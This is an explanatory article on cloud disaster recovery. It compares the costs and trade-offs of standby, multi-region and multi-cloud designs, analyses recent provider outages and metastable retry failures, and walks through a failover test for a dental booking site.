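A warm backup can be either a pilot light or a warm standby. A pilot light keeps an up-to-date database running in the second region but leaves the application's servers switched off, while a warm standby also runs a small copy of the application. AWS's *Disaster recovery options in the cloud* distinguishes them by whether the backup can handle requests before anyone turns something on. In October 2025 a pilot light could have worked, but its owners would have had to launch servers at the same time as many other customers leaving the Virginia region. The Uptime Institute (2022) warns that designs of this kind can recover slowly and that capacity isn't always available.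 A larger standby relies less on the control plane, as AWS's *REL13-BP02 Use defined recovery strategies to meet the recovery objectives* (2022) points out. The team should also check its account limits in the backup region, since an application that needs forty servers can't launch them all under a limit of ten.

Two active regions both serve users all the time, and when one fails, the other takes all the traffic. Each region therefore needs enough capacity, or enough room to grow, to carry the whole load. This design would have kept most applications running through Amazon's outage. The delayed copies of DynamoDB tables had caught up by 2:32 a.m.

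With two active regions, rather than one and a standby, two patients can book the same appointment at the same moment, one through each region. DynamoDB's copied tables keep the last write when changes conflict, so one patient's booking would disappear after the site had confirmed it. The programmers can avoid this by sending all changes to one region or by assigning each dental practice to a single region. They still need dated backups, for the same reason as with the code mirror.

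Two active clouds are the only design in the table that can survive the failure of a whole provider. Uptime Institute's *AWS outage* (2025) concludes that a multi-cloud application would not have suffered in October 2025. That is true only if the part outside Amazon did not depend on anything inside it. Google Cloud's documentation warns that when components in two clouds depend on each other, the whole system is less available than its least available component. If the dental site ran servers in two clouds but kept its only patient database in one, every booking would still fail whenever that cloud did. If each cloud's servers also needed the other's, and both clouds were available 99.9% of the time and failed independently, the site would be up about 99.8% of the time, less than with one cloud.

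### Buying a second DNS provider

A second DNS provider protects the customer's own domain name against a failure like Dyn's, but not one like Amazon's. It costs very little for a small site. Amazon's long-standing list price for DNS is 50 cents a month per domain plus 40 cents per million queries. Providers that also steer traffic between clouds usually charge more and may want a contract.

The main work in using two DNS providers is keeping their records identical. The standard method is a zone transfer, in which one provider's servers copy records from the other's. Amazon's Route 53 doesn't support zone transfers, so a team that uses it needs a tool that writes every change to both providers. Some features aren't standardized, so a record that follows an Amazon load balancer or changes when a health check fails may have no equivalent at the second provider. If the domain uses signed records,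 each provider must also publish the other's signing keys, or some resolvers will reject the answers.

Before paying, the programmers should confirm that the two DNS providers use separate networks and that neither resells the other's service. They then list both providers' name servers with their registrar, the company through which they rent the domain name, and run a daily script that queries each provider directly and compares the answers. The registrar remains a single point of failure, but mostly for changes, since existing records keep working while its website is down.

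*When the Cloud Breaks* (Murphy, 2025) argues for putting health checks and traffic steering outside the main cloud. Many written failover procedures assumed access to Amazon's management tools, which some customers couldn't reach during the October 2025 outage. Murphy works for Akamai, which sells such services, but the argument is sound for anyone with a second place to send users. Without one, an extra DNS provider would still direct users to a site that was down.

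### Measured and modelled costs

*When high availability hurts sustainability* (Rogers, 2025) modelled a small application at Amazon's prices and combined the costs with records of cloud outages in 2024. The baseline was an application in one location with no protection.

| Design | Added cost | Average downtime per year | Downtime in the worst regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standby in a second zone | 14% | 2.9 hours | 10.8 hours |
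| Pilot light in a second region | 50% | 2.6 hours | 5.3 hours |
| Two active regions | Roughly 100% | Similar to pilot light | Similar to pilot light |

Rogers says only that the pilot light costs about half as much as two active regions. The 100% in the table is based on the assumption that this refers to the added cost. That fits Rogers's earlier study, *Public Cloud Costs Versus Resiliency*, which found that protection against a regional failure could more than double the bill. The earlier study also found that spreading an application across zones added 45% to the cost, and that a backup in another region added only five percentage points more. The 45% is much higher than the 14% above, probably because it covers servers running in several zones at once rather than one set on standby.

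On average, a second region costs a lot for the downtime it prevents. Suppose the unprotected application costs $100,000 a year. Moving from a standby zone to a pilot light adds $36,000 and saves an average of 18 minutes of downtime, or $120,000 for each hour saved. In the worst regions, it saves five and a half hours, at about $6,500 an hour, but nobody knows in advance which regions those will be. Of the 116 regions that the Uptime Institute examined for 2024, 29 had no incidents, so many customers who bought no protection that year turned out not to need it.

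The best available figures for two clouds are older. Uptime Institute's *Comparative availabilities of resilient cloud architectures* used providers' status records from 2022 to estimate an average availability of 99.9995%, which allows less than three minutes of downtime a year. In the worst case, two clouds were only marginally better than two regions and cost substantially more. The estimate is based on outages providers reported, so it leaves out the mistakes customers make while running two clouds, which critics of multi-cloud worry about most.

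Practitioners' estimates vary. Barking Iguana's *Choosing Among the Four AWS DR Strategies*, an engineer's guide, puts the running cost of a cold backup at 5–10% of the production system's, a pilot light at 15–25% and a warm standby at 30–50%. Its pilot light estimate is far lower than Rogers's, perhaps because the production system already runs in several zones, which would make the same backup a smaller share of a larger bill. AWS's *Multi-Region fundamental 1* says that a typical multi-region design can cost twice as much as one region. It also advises customers who don't need to recover within minutes or a few hours to consider waiting for Amazon to fix the region, even though Amazon would earn more from selling them a second one.

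Most of the expense of a second cloud comes from managing it rather than from server prices. Each provider has its own permissions, key storage, network rules and activity logs, and the team has to learn and secure both sets. When a programmer leaves, someone must remove that person's access from both clouds. An attacker can get the patient records by breaking into whichever cloud is less carefully guarded.

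The team also loses features that work only within one provider. Amazon's Aurora database, for instance, typically copies changes to another region in under a second and can make that copy the main database in under a minute. It has no equivalent feature for switching to Google's cloud. The programmers would have to choose a database that both clouds can run, set up the copying themselves and decide which copy to treat as the main one when the connection breaks. Giving up some convenience for a second cloud may be reasonable, but the team does without it every month, whether or not a cloud fails.

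### Data transfer and the EU's ban on switching charges

Cloud providers charge for *egress*, the transfer of data out of their systems. Cloud Codex's *Multi-region* gives a price of $0.02 a gigabyte between two Amazon regions, so copying 10 terabytes a day costs about $6,000 a month. Copying it to a rival cloud usually costs several times more, because the provider charges for it as internet traffic. Amazon's list price for that traffic has long started at about $0.09 a gigabyte. The dental site's programmers can ignore the fee because their database changes by perhaps a few megabytes a day, but a company that copies video or sensor readings can't.

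From 12 January 2027, the EU's Data Act will bar cloud providers from charging customers to switch to another provider or to their own machines. The European Commission's *Data Act explained* confirms that the ban includes egress fees. Until then, providers may charge no more than the switch costs them. The ban will matter less to customers leaving the largest clouds, since Google, Amazon and Microsoft began waiving egress fees for departing customers in 2024.

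Despite the ban, Article 34 of the Act lets providers pass on the actual cost of egress when a customer uses two cloud services in parallel, according to Nordqvist (2026) in *EU cloud switching fees end in January*. DATUREX's *Art. 34 Data Act* describes the limit as cost without margin. Some providers charge less than the law allows. Google, for example, announced free transfers for parallel use by EU and UK customers in September 2025. Customers elsewhere depend on what their provider offers.

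Nordqvist also lists costs that a ban on switching fees does not remove, such as engineers' time, paying two providers during the move and rebuilding features that the new cloud lacks. A customer who leaves a fixed-term contract early may also owe a penalty. Greenberg Traurig's *EU Digital Omnibus Package Proposes Amendments to Data Act* describes proposed amendments that would expressly allow such penalties if they are proportionate. The amendments would also exempt some older contracts from other switching duties, but keep the ban on switching fees. The Council of the EU, which represents member governments, agreed its position on 21 October, according to its *Digital rulebook* (2026). The amendments are not yet law, so a team signing a contract this winter should ask for its exit terms in writing.

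Rival clouds have also become easier to connect. In late November 2025, Amazon and Google introduced a preview of a jointly built private link that customers can set up in minutes instead of waiting weeks for network equipment. Amazon said Microsoft's Azure would follow in 2026. A buyer should check that the link covers the regions the buyer needs and comes with an uptime guarantee. The link makes copying data simpler, but it can become a shared dependency. If bookings in one cloud wait for a reply from the other, a broken link stops both, so the programmers should disconnect the link in a test and see whether each side keeps working.

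### When does a second cloud pay for itself?

The figures in this example are illustrative. A company runs in several zones of one region and expects a 15-hour regional outage every two years, or an average of 7.5 hours a year. A second active cloud would prevent nine tenths of that downtime, or 6.75 hours a year. It would cost $600,000 a year: $260,000 for servers and databases, $240,000 for one and a half engineers, $60,000 for security work and $40,000 for data transfer.

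Break-even cost of downtime = $600,000 ÷ 6.75 hours ≈ $89,000 an hour

If an hour down costs the company less than about $89,000, it would lose less money by accepting the outages.

Assuming a long outage every two years may be too pessimistic. Roman Siewko, a consultant whose figures InfoQ quotes, puts Amazon's availability at 99.84% for the year to 25 October 2025 but 99.95% over five years. The five-year figure means about 22 hours of downtime, and the October outage accounted for roughly 15 of them. If downtime averages 4.4 hours a year and nine tenths of it is again avoided, the break-even rises to about $152,000 an hour.

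The calculation also makes the second cloud look better by comparing it with doing nothing. If a warm standby in another region costs $150,000 a year and avoids six of the 7.5 hours, it pays for itself when an outage costs the company $25,000 an hour. The second cloud costs $450,000 a year more than the standby and saves only another 45 minutes, so the company would have to lose $600,000 an hour to justify the upgrade.

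That result changes a lot if whole providers fail, because a warm standby with the same provider may fail too. The table adds one eight-hour provider failure every four years, and the second cloud would avoid nine tenths of that downtime. The table also accounts for outages that the more complicated system might cause.

| Assumption | Extra hours the second cloud avoids per year | Break-even against the warm standby |
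|---|---|---|
| Only regions fail | 0.75 | $600,000 an hour |
| The provider also fails for 8 hours every four years | 2.55 | $176,000 an hour |
| The same, but running two clouds causes 2 hours of new outages a year | 0.55 | $818,000 an hour |

The decision depends mainly on two numbers that few companies have measured. The cost of an hour of downtime is the easier one to estimate, but it is also easy to inflate. A shop should count lost profit rather than lost sales, and leave out customers who come back the next day. Averages from other firms don't help much. CRN's *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026 (So Far)* (2026) cites an estimate from the monitoring company Splunk that the world's 2,000 largest companies lose an average of $300 million a year each to unplanned outages. That figure includes outages a second cloud wouldn't prevent, and it isn't a cost per hour. A company also shouldn't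 expect its provider to cover the loss, since Uptime Institute's *Cloud availability comes at a price* (2025) describes the compensation in cloud service guarantees as minimal.

### How Google's failure reached Cloudflare

On 12 June 2025 a fault spread through Google's cloud worldwide in seconds. Google traced it to Service Control, the system that checks whether each API request has permission and is within the customer's limits. Two weeks earlier, engineers had added a new kind of check, but it never ran during its gradual rollout because no rule used it yet. Then someone added a rule with blank fields. Google's databases copied the rule to every region, and Service Control crashed in each one when it read the blank fields.

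Google's engineers found the cause within ten minutes and switched off the new check everywhere within about 40. Most regions recovered quickly, but recovery in the large Iowa region took up to two hours and 40 minutes because so many copies of Service Control restarted at once that they overloaded their shared database. Virtual machines already running stayed up, but customers couldn't reliably use the APIs to manage them or to reach many other services. A customer with a standby in another Google region might have been unable to activate it.

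Some Cloudflare services went down too. Workers KV, a data store that many Cloudflare products use for settings and sign-in details, kept part of its central data with Google and failed for almost two and a half hours. New sign-ins through Cloudflare's access-control product failed, as did parts of its AI, video and image services. Cloudflare's DNS, caching and basic website protection kept working.

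A company with no Google contract could still have had its staff locked out if it ran its application at Amazon and signed staff in through Cloudflare. A company that used Google as its main cloud and Cloudflare as an independent backup could have lost parts of both.

Cloudflare had earlier used a second storage provider for Workers KV, but removed it while rebuilding the system, partly because the two copies sometimes disagreed. This is good evidence for both sides of the multi-cloud debate, since keeping the copies consistent had caused real trouble, but removing one provider left a gap in redundancy that a failure soon exposed.

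Customers can look for such overlaps by checking each supplier's incident history for 12 June 2025 (Google), 20 October 2025 (Amazon) and 29 October 2025 (Azure), when those clouds had outages. If a supplier reported trouble during one of them, it probably depended on that cloud at the time. A clean record is weaker evidence, because the supplier may have been lucky, had a problem without announcing it, or changed clouds since.

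### Are two regions enough?

In Tom's Guide's *How many more AWS outages until the internet builds a real backup*, Debanjan Saha, a former general manager at AWS, argues that companies should plan beyond a single region and, where possible, beyond a single provider. Saha considers the cost well worth it where uptime is critical.

The advocates' best evidence is that providers have failed across regions. Google did in June 2025, and on 29 October a faulty configuration spread through Azure Front Door, Microsoft's worldwide service for routing web traffic. The Azure failure also disrupted sign-in to Microsoft 365 (mayukhsuri, *When Even the Cloud Caught a Cold*, 2025). A site with healthy servers in two Azure regions could still have been unreachable if all its visitors came through Front Door. Uptime Institute's *Cloud availability improved in 2025* (2026) says that even customers who had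 planned to fail over to another region probably had downtime in the 2025 Google and Azure outages.

A provider can also fail one customer while working normally for everyone else. On 19 May 2026, Google's automated systems suspended the account of Railway, a company that hosts other people's applications, and took many of those applications down, according to IncidentHub's *H1 2026 Cloud SaaS Reliability Report*. A backup in another Google region doesn't protect against a suspension if it belongs to the same account.

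Critics reply that these events are rare and that multi-cloud systems are hard to run. The Uptime Institute's analysis of the Amazon outage said that no large provider's entire cloud had ever failed and that two regions are cheaper and much simpler than two clouds. The claim about entire clouds is narrowly true, since Google's running machines stayed up during the June outage, but that would not have helped a customer whose application needed Google's APIs. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, recommends making one region resilient first, then considering several regions of the same provider, with close attention to services the provider runs globally.

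The critics' claim that complexity causes outages is plausible, and Cloudflare's inconsistent copies are a small example. Andy Lawrence of the Uptime Institute, quoted in DigiWorld's *Uptime publishes Annual Outage Analysis Report 2026*, expects complicated interactions between systems to cause more failures. But nobody seems to have measured how much downtime multi-cloud customers cause themselves, so the two hours in the break-even example could be far too high or too low. Commercial interests don't show who is right either, since Amazon benefits when customers buy a second Amazon region and Akamai benefits when they look elsewhere.

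For most organisations, the critics have the better argument about running two *active* clouds. But the provider-wide failures are a good reason to store a recent copy of the data with another company, under a separate account and login, and to have a simple way to keep the most important function going. A bank might show balances from the second cloud but not accept payments there. The dental practice could keep an encrypted copy of its database at another provider, along with a printable list of the week's appointments. Neither arrangement needs a permanent team of multi-cloud engineers.

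It also helps to identify which global service is the weak point. A company worried about another Front Door failure could add a second route to its existing servers through a different content delivery network, which is likely to cost much less than moving the servers.

### A decision table

The money bands below are for the illustrative company, so a team should replace them with its own break-even figures. A larger or simpler system may justify a second cloud sooner.

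Preventing almost all data loss is difficult even when a site can tolerate downtime. The application has to wait until both regions have saved a change before it confirms the change to the user, which slows every booking a little. If the regions lose contact, the site must either stop taking bookings or risk losing some. A news site that changes only a few times a day has little data to keep in sync, so running it on two clouds is much easier than running a payment system that way.

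The dental practice belongs in the top row and the middle column, because an hour offline does it little harm but each lost booking affects a patient. Every design in the table also needs dated backups. A second DNS provider is worth considering in any row if someone will keep its records up to date.

| Cost of an hour down | Can lose a day of data | Can lose a few minutes | Can lose almost nothing |
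|---|---|---|---|
| Under $5,000 | Several zones and a nightly backup elsewhere | Several zones and a continuously updated database copy elsewhere | Several zones, with each change saved in two regions before confirmation |
| $5,000–$25,000 | Cold backup with a scripted rebuild | Pilot light | Pilot light, with each change saved in both regions |
| $25,000–$175,000 | Warm standby | Warm standby | Warm standby, with each change saved in both regions |
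| Over $175,000 | Two active clouds | Two active regions, with essential functions in a second cloud | Two active regions, with each change saved in both and backups in a second cloud |

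## Limiting retries and testing failover

A team that pays for a second region still has to get its system working there during an outage. Switching regions may fail the first time anyone tries it, and retries can overload the backup or keep the main system down long after the original fault is gone.

### Why an outage can outlast its trigger

At 2:19 a.m. Pacific time on 20 September 2015, a brief network disruption affected some of the storage servers behind Amazon's DynamoDB. Most customers couldn't use the database normally again until 7:10. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption and Related Impacts*, each storage server regularly requests a list of the data it should hold from a central metadata service, and it stops serving customers if the response takes too long. A popular new feature had made many of these responses much larger. After the disruption,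 many servers sent requests at once, the metadata service responded too slowly, and the servers retried. The retries slowed the service further, so servers the disruption hadn't affected also timed out. Soon about 55% of customers' requests were failing.

Engineers tried to add capacity to the metadata service, but it was too busy to accept their commands. They were able to expand it only after pausing requests to it at 5:06.

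This is a *metastable failure*, in which a system's own reactions keep it overloaded after the trigger has gone. *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson et al., 2021) set out the theory, and *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson et al., 2022) extended it. A *stable* system has a light enough load to recover from a temporary overload without help. A *vulnerable* system works normally, but an overload can cause a metastable failure. The reaction that keeps the system overloaded is called the *sustaining effect*.

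Operators often choose to run vulnerable systems because these cost less to run. For example, a database that can handle 300 requests a second can support a service that receives 3,000 if a cache of stored answers handles nine in ten. If the cache fails, the database receives ten times what it can handle. Its replies time out, so nothing refills the cache, and the outage continues even after the cache server is repaired.

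Huang and colleagues studied 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations. Retries sustained more than half of them, and engineers usually had to reduce the load to recover. The researchers picked these cases from hundreds of public incident reports, many of which lacked detail, so the study can't show what share of all outages are metastable. Brooker (2021) thinks Bronson and colleagues overstated the novelty of the idea, because control engineers and operations researchers already knew of similar problems.

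A model in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) helps show where the tipping point lies. A server can answer 35 requests per time step and normally receives 30. Clients repeat any request that goes unanswered for four steps. If demand doubles to 60 for three steps, about 75 requests pile up. The last of them waits roughly two steps, so nobody retries. Once demand returns to normal, the server can handle five extra requests per step and clears the queue in 15 steps.

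If the surge lasts ten steps instead, at least 250 requests pile up, more than the server can handle in seven steps. Clients now send every new request at least twice before they get an answer. Even after demand returns to 30, at least 60 requests arrive per step, and the queue keeps growing. The server spends much of its time answering requests it has already answered.

Farahbakhsh and colleagues argue that "overload" describes only the symptom. They attribute the failure to components that disrupt one another as each tries to recover, and to bad scheduling that lets the disruption outweigh recovery. If the server in their model answers original requests before retries, the failure disappears without any extra capacity. They also describe a gaming platform where the same kind of loop made the number of active servers repeatedly rise and fall.

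### How three attempts become 27

When several layers of software each retry failed requests, the attempts multiply. Suppose the dental site's chat window sends a question up to three times, the site's server tries up to three times to answer each one, and the AI company's code library makes up to three attempts for each of the server's tries. If the AI service is failing, one patient's question becomes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 requests. Each layer's code looks reasonable to a programmer because it shows only three attempts. If a coding agent then runs a failing test three times, the total for that test is 81 requests.

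The Amazon Builders' Library article *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter* calls retries "selfish" because a client that retries takes more of the server's time to improve its own chance of success. In the article's example, retries across five layers produce 243 requests. During GitHub's disruption on 17 August, a retry bug raised traffic to one Copilot service about tenfold, according to StatusCake's *What Broke GitHub on August 17* (2026).

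The remedy is to retry in only one layer, and Google's *Handling Overload* recommends the layer directly above the one that is failing. If that layer's attempts all fail, it should return an error that means the other layers should not retry. The dental site's programmers can keep the library's three attempts and turn off retries in the browser and the server, which reduces 27 requests to three.

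Retrying can also repeat an action that already worked. If a booking succeeds but the confirmation gets lost, a second attempt may book another appointment. Programmers give each booking a unique number before sending it, so the server can recognise a repeat.

Huang and colleagues give a formula for the load below which a system always recovers once the trigger is gone:

stable load = normal capacity ÷ (largest increase in work × largest loss of capacity)

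Both terms in brackets are factors, so a value of 3 means retries can triple the work or overload can cut capacity to a third. Charapko (2024) warns in *It Is OK to Be Metastable* that avoiding the vulnerable state is costly and sometimes impossible. The table applies the formula to Charapko's example, a system that has a capacity of 1,000 requests a second and normally receives 750. It assumes that overload increases the work but doesn't reduce capacity.

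| Retry rule | Largest increase in work | Load below which it always recovers | Capacity needed for 750 a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retries | 1 | 1,000 | 750 |
| Retries limited to 10% of requests | 1.1 | 909 | 825 |
| Three attempts at one layer | 3 | 333 | 2,250 |
| Three attempts at each of three layers | 27 | 37 | 20,250 |
| Unlimited retries | No limit | None | No amount is enough |

Limiting retries is therefore far cheaper than buying enough servers to absorb them. Real systems need more capacity than the table shows, because overloaded servers often slow down or crash. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) combines mathematical models, simulations and emulated services to predict when a system is vulnerable. *Modeling Metastability* (Haeberlen, 2025) offers a simpler model for the same purpose.

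### What each defence gives up

Exponential backoff makes a client wait longer, on average, after each failure. Jitter makes the wait random, so that clients that failed together don't all return together. AWS's *Retry behavior* gives this rule:

delay = random number from 0 to 1 × the smaller of 20 seconds and (base × 2ⁿ)

Here n is 0 for the first retry and 1 for the second. The base is 50 milliseconds for a temporary fault and one second if the service refused the request because of a rate limit. With AWS's usual three attempts, users wait an average of 75 milliseconds longer in the first case and 1.5 seconds longer in the second. Backoff does little to help the service during a long outage because it delays retries without preventing them.

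Backoff can also fail when it is needed. In December 2021, a surge of connections congested Amazon's internal network in Virginia for almost seven hours. AWS (2021) reported that the clients' backoff code had been well tested and in use for years, but a hidden defect kept the clients from slowing down enough.

A retry budget limits the total number of retries. Google allows three attempts per request but stops a client from retrying once retries reach 10% of its requests. In a severe overload, the 10% limit cuts worst-case traffic from almost three times normal to about 1.1 times. AWS's client software starts with 500 tokens and uses 14 for each retry after a temporary error, so it can make 35 retries before it runs out. It regains one token when a request succeeds the first time. When the tokens run out, the software reports errors immediately. AWS made these rules the default on 10 November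 2026, though not yet for every programming language.

AWS says the budget starts to drain when about 22% of requests fail. That fits the token rules if each attempt fails at random. If the same requests fail on all three attempts, each uses 28 tokens, and the budget starts to drain at a failure rate of only about 3.4%. With a budget, some requests will therefore fail that another attempt would have saved. A budget also suits the dental site's chat window poorly, because 10% of 40 questions a day is only four retries. A limit of three attempts per question is enough there.

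A circuit breaker stops all calls to a service once errors pass a threshold, then tries again after a pause. The chat window's rule of changing models after three failed test questions is a simple circuit breaker. A breaker reduces the load on the failing service and spares patients a long wait, but it also blocks calls that would have succeeded. Amazon Builders' Library prefers token budgets because breakers make a system switch suddenly between two modes, which is hard to test and can delay recovery. This matters less for the chat window, which can offer another model and a telephone number.

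*Load shedding* rejects less important work so that the rest can succeed. Google gives every request one of four priorities and rejects the lowest first. A build platform could start with coding agents' routine test runs, since an agent can wait an hour more easily than someone with an urgent security fix. Shedding gives some users errors, and rejecting requests takes work that can itself overload a server. Google's clients therefore hold back some requests when the server has recently rejected many.

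Engineers may also have to cut traffic by much more than seems necessary. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures* describes a service that works at 10,000 requests a second and starts crashing at 11,000. If only a tenth of its servers are still healthy, cutting traffic to 9,000 won't stop the crashes. Traffic has to fall to about 1,000 before the other servers can restart and stay up.

With spare capacity, a system can absorb a small surge without rejecting anyone, but the team pays for that capacity all year. Google warns that any amount may be too little if a large part of the system goes down.

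A team can also avoid needing the control plane during an outage by having enough servers running beforehand. This works only while no servers need replacing. In Amazon's 2021 outage, many of the servers behind its API Gateway got into a bad state, and the automatic system for replacing them couldn't launch new ones. The team also has to pay for idle servers and accept that settings may be out of date until the control plane returns.

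### GitHub's failover of 20 August 2026

GitHub had a second region available on 20 August but couldn't move to it at first. Copilot's cloud agent keeps the status of its tasks in a database run by another company, and one region of that database failed. Engineers started a failover, but it had no effect. GitHub blamed a storage setting that slowed the handover from the failed region. The engineers then forced that region offline and moved the processing to a healthy one.

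The delays continued because the database was still slow to save changes. The programs that recorded status updates could run only a fixed number of jobs in parallel, which was enough for normal delays but not for these. The backlog cleared after engineers added processing capacity and the failed region began to recover. GitHub (2026) reported delays of up to 60 to 90 minutes for some users.

A backlog can take much longer to clear than the fault that caused it. Suppose 100 updates arrive each second, the programs can process 120, and processing stops for three hours. Clearing the backlog then takes

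3 hours × 100 ÷ (120 − 100) = 15 hours

If the programs can process 200 a second, it takes three hours.

GitHub's status page lists the delays as starting at 13:57 UTC, but its monthly report lists the incident as starting at 14:43. GitHub doesn't explain the 46-minute gap, which may be the time it took to notice the problem.

A rehearsal could have exposed the storage setting, but only if the test database had the same setting as the live one. GitHub is removing the setting and plans to write a tested list of fallback regions in order of preference, so that engineers don't have to choose a region during an outage.

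### A failover test, step by step

The dental site runs in several zones of one region and keeps an up-to-date copy of its database in a second region. The programmers want to know whether the site could run from that copy. The times and numbers below are invented.

1. *State the failure.* They write: "At 7 p.m. the main region stops responding, and nobody can use the provider's management tools there." The test passes if the site takes bookings again within four hours and loses no more than five minutes of them. They also agree when to abandon it. The first test uses a duplicate of the site with the live settings and invented patients. A later one uses the live site on an evening when the practice is closed.

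2. *Cut the dependency.* They block network traffic to and from the region instead of shutting the database down. An orderly shutdown gives a database time to send its last changes to the copy, which a real outage may not. They also block the AI service on their laptops, because their coding agent normally writes their database commands. In another test, the database accepts connections but never replies, since software that handles an error well may still wait indefinitely for an answer.

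3. *Measure detection and recovery.* The alarm sounds after six minutes. The programmers spend 25 minutes deciding whether to wait for the region, then ten making the copy the main database. Starting the servers takes 80 minutes, because their script requests a type of machine that the second region doesn't have. They change the DNS record, and the last old answers expire an hour later. The total is just over three hours. A faster alarm would save almost nothing, but correcting the script could save more than an hour.

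4. *Check the data.* Before the test, a script began making a numbered booking every ten seconds. The old database reached number 412 and the copy has 397, so 15 bookings, or two and a half minutes' worth, are missing. The programmers also check that the site can't write to the old database when it comes back. Otherwise the practice could end up with two different appointment books.

5. *Return to normal.* They recover the 15 missing bookings from the old database and add them to the new one, checking for appointments that now clash. They then rebuild the old database from the new one and move back on another quiet evening. A busier site should bring users back gradually, because newly started servers have empty caches and answer more slowly.

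6. *Record what broke.* They list each problem with the name of the person who will fix it and a date. The script needs a different machine type, and the instructions need a rule for when to stop waiting. They repeat the failed steps after the fixes, because a corrected script is still an untested one.

Teams that run larger services should also test them under heavy load. Google advises increasing the load on each component until it fails, then returning the load to normal to see whether the component recovers without help. This tests for metastable failure but can also cause it. Huang and colleagues describe a load test at Twitter on a busy day that left a core service failing too many requests for many minutes, until engineers restarted it. Anyone who tests a live system this way needs a way to reduce the load quickly.

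### Recovery tools that need the failed system

A repair tool has a *circular dependency* if it needs the system it is supposed to repair. Facebook's locked-out engineers had this problem in 2021. Amazon's engineers had it two months later because their monitoring and deployment tools depended on the congested network.

GitHub keeps its own source code on GitHub. In an article on deployment safety, it says it has a separate mirror for releasing fixes and stored builds for rolling back. These don't help if a deployment script needs GitHub for something else. For example, if a database fault stops GitHub from serving downloads, engineers may need to run a script on each database machine to fix it, but the script would fail if it had to download something from GitHub.

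| Kind of dependency | How the script fails |
|---|---|
| Direct | It tries to download a tool from GitHub |
| Hidden | It uses a tool already on the machine, but the tool checks GitHub for updates when it starts |
| Transient | It calls another internal service, which tries to download something from GitHub |

Blocking GitHub on those machines to test the script would cut off a connection they need to serve customers during a deployment. GitHub therefore restricts only the script, using eBPF, which runs small programs inside the core of the Linux operating system. The script runs in its own group of processes, and an eBPF filter sends that group's DNS lookups to a program with a list of forbidden names. If the script or one of its tools looks up a forbidden name, the filter blocks the request and records the command responsible, so the team learns of the problem during an ordinary release.

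GitHub took six months to introduce the system and expects some circular dependencies to still get through. The filter can't detect a download in a part of the script that runs only in emergencies. It also covers only the script's own connections, so it would probably miss a download by another service unless that service is on the list too.

The dental site's programmers already block GitHub on their whole backup build server when they rehearse a release, so they don't need eBPF. They can still copy the part of GitHub's system that lists every domain name a deployment looks up. Any name missing from their list of suppliers is a dependency they didn't know about.

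### Signs that a backup would fail

A backup that has never carried the full load may be too small. The chat window's second model normally handles one conversation in twenty, so it would get twenty times its usual traffic if the main model failed. The team should test it with a full busy hour's traffic, or at least a simulation of it.

A backup that shares sign-in or DNS with the main system is another warning sign, because working servers are useless if nobody can log in or find their address. People who are already signed in may not notice the problem. During the 2015 DynamoDB failure, customers already logged in to Amazon's management website stayed connected, while others waited a long time to get in. Testers should therefore sign out first, clear any stored DNS answers and use a device that has never connected to the backup.

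A backup may also depend on the failed platform when it starts, even if it runs well afterward. It might download its program from GitHub, fetch a password from the main region or get its settings from the main database. In Amazon's 2021 outage, customers' containers kept running, but those that stopped couldn't restart. A standby that has been on for months can have the same weakness without anyone noticing, so the test should switch the standby off, block its access to the main platform and start the standby again.

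## Reducing the risks that no single customer can remove

The dental site's programmers can test their own standby by switching it off and seeing whether it starts again. They can't run that test on GitHub or a cloud region, and they can't control how many other practices depend on the same services. Only governments, providers or large groups of customers can reduce those risks.

### Why sensible choices leave everyone exposed

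Suppose a company sells booking software to 500 dental practices and expects six hours of regional outages a year. Each hour of outage costs the company $2,000 in refunds and support calls, and costs each practice $100 in wasted staff time. A standby in another region would cost the company $60,000 a year and prevent five of the six hours. It would save the practices $250,000 but the company only $10,000, so the company doesn't buy one.

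The practices could pay for the standby themselves, at $120 a year each. But they can't check whether it would work, and a rival could promise the same protection without building it.

The harm can also reach people who never chose the supplier. When Microsoft's email failed in November 2026, some British hospital patients lost their appointments, and marshals were ordered to suspend the day's evictions, according to The Straits Times' *Outlook outage* (2026).

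A company that wants to avoid a shared dependency may not be able to find it. The Internet Society, a non-profit that promotes an open internet, points out that organisations often don't know all their indirect dependencies. *The AI Resilience Gap* describes how individually reasonable choices of AI model become a collective weakness. The same can happen with backups if most users of one model choose the same alternative.

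### Market shares and what they count

The three largest cloud providers received about 61% of worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to figures from the research firm Synergy reported in *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026).

| Company | Share, third quarter of 2025 | Share, third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 29% | 26% |
| Microsoft | 20% | 19% |
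| Google | 13% | 16% |
| Oracle | 3% | 4% |
| Alibaba | 4% | 4% |

The combined share of the top three cloud providers rose from 61% to 63% over the two years to late 2025, according to Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025), but has since fallen back to 61%. Meanwhile, the market grew by 55% in a year, to $168 billion a quarter. Amazon's share fell, but its cloud sales rose by 39%, so more business depends on Amazon than before.

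These shares measure spending on rented computing, platforms for building applications and hosted private clouds, not the number of organisations that would stop working in an outage. An AI company that spends a billion dollars renting chips to train a model counts as much as thousands of small firms whose websites run in the same cloud.

Economists often measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage share and adding the results. The 2026 figures give about 1,360, well below 1,800, the threshold for a highly concentrated market in the 2023 US merger guidelines. Two randomly chosen dollars of cloud spending therefore have about a 14% chance of going to the same company. But concentration can be higher in one country or one type of service than it is worldwide, and the measure counts companies separately even when one runs on another. Anthropic, for example, has a 2% share in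 Synergy's ranking but rents capacity from all three leaders.

Code hosting has no comparable figure. In Stack Overflow's 2022 survey of programmers, about 87% used GitHub for personal projects and 56% used it at work. These are shares of programmers, many of whom use several hosts, and the data is four years old.

Measurements of AI services are also weak. Synergy puts SpaceX, which owns xAI, at 3% and OpenAI at about 1%, but it counts them as sellers of cloud infrastructure. The investment firm Menlo Ventures estimated in late 2025 that Anthropic received 40% of what companies spend on language models, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. Menlo owns part of Anthropic, and its estimate may be out of date because this market can change a lot in a year. The estimate also leaves out consumers, most of whom use ChatGPT.

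### What the collective remedies would change

| Remedy | What it could improve | Who pays | Measured effect on outages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervising critical providers | Chance of failure and time to recover | Providers, and probably their customers through prices | None published |
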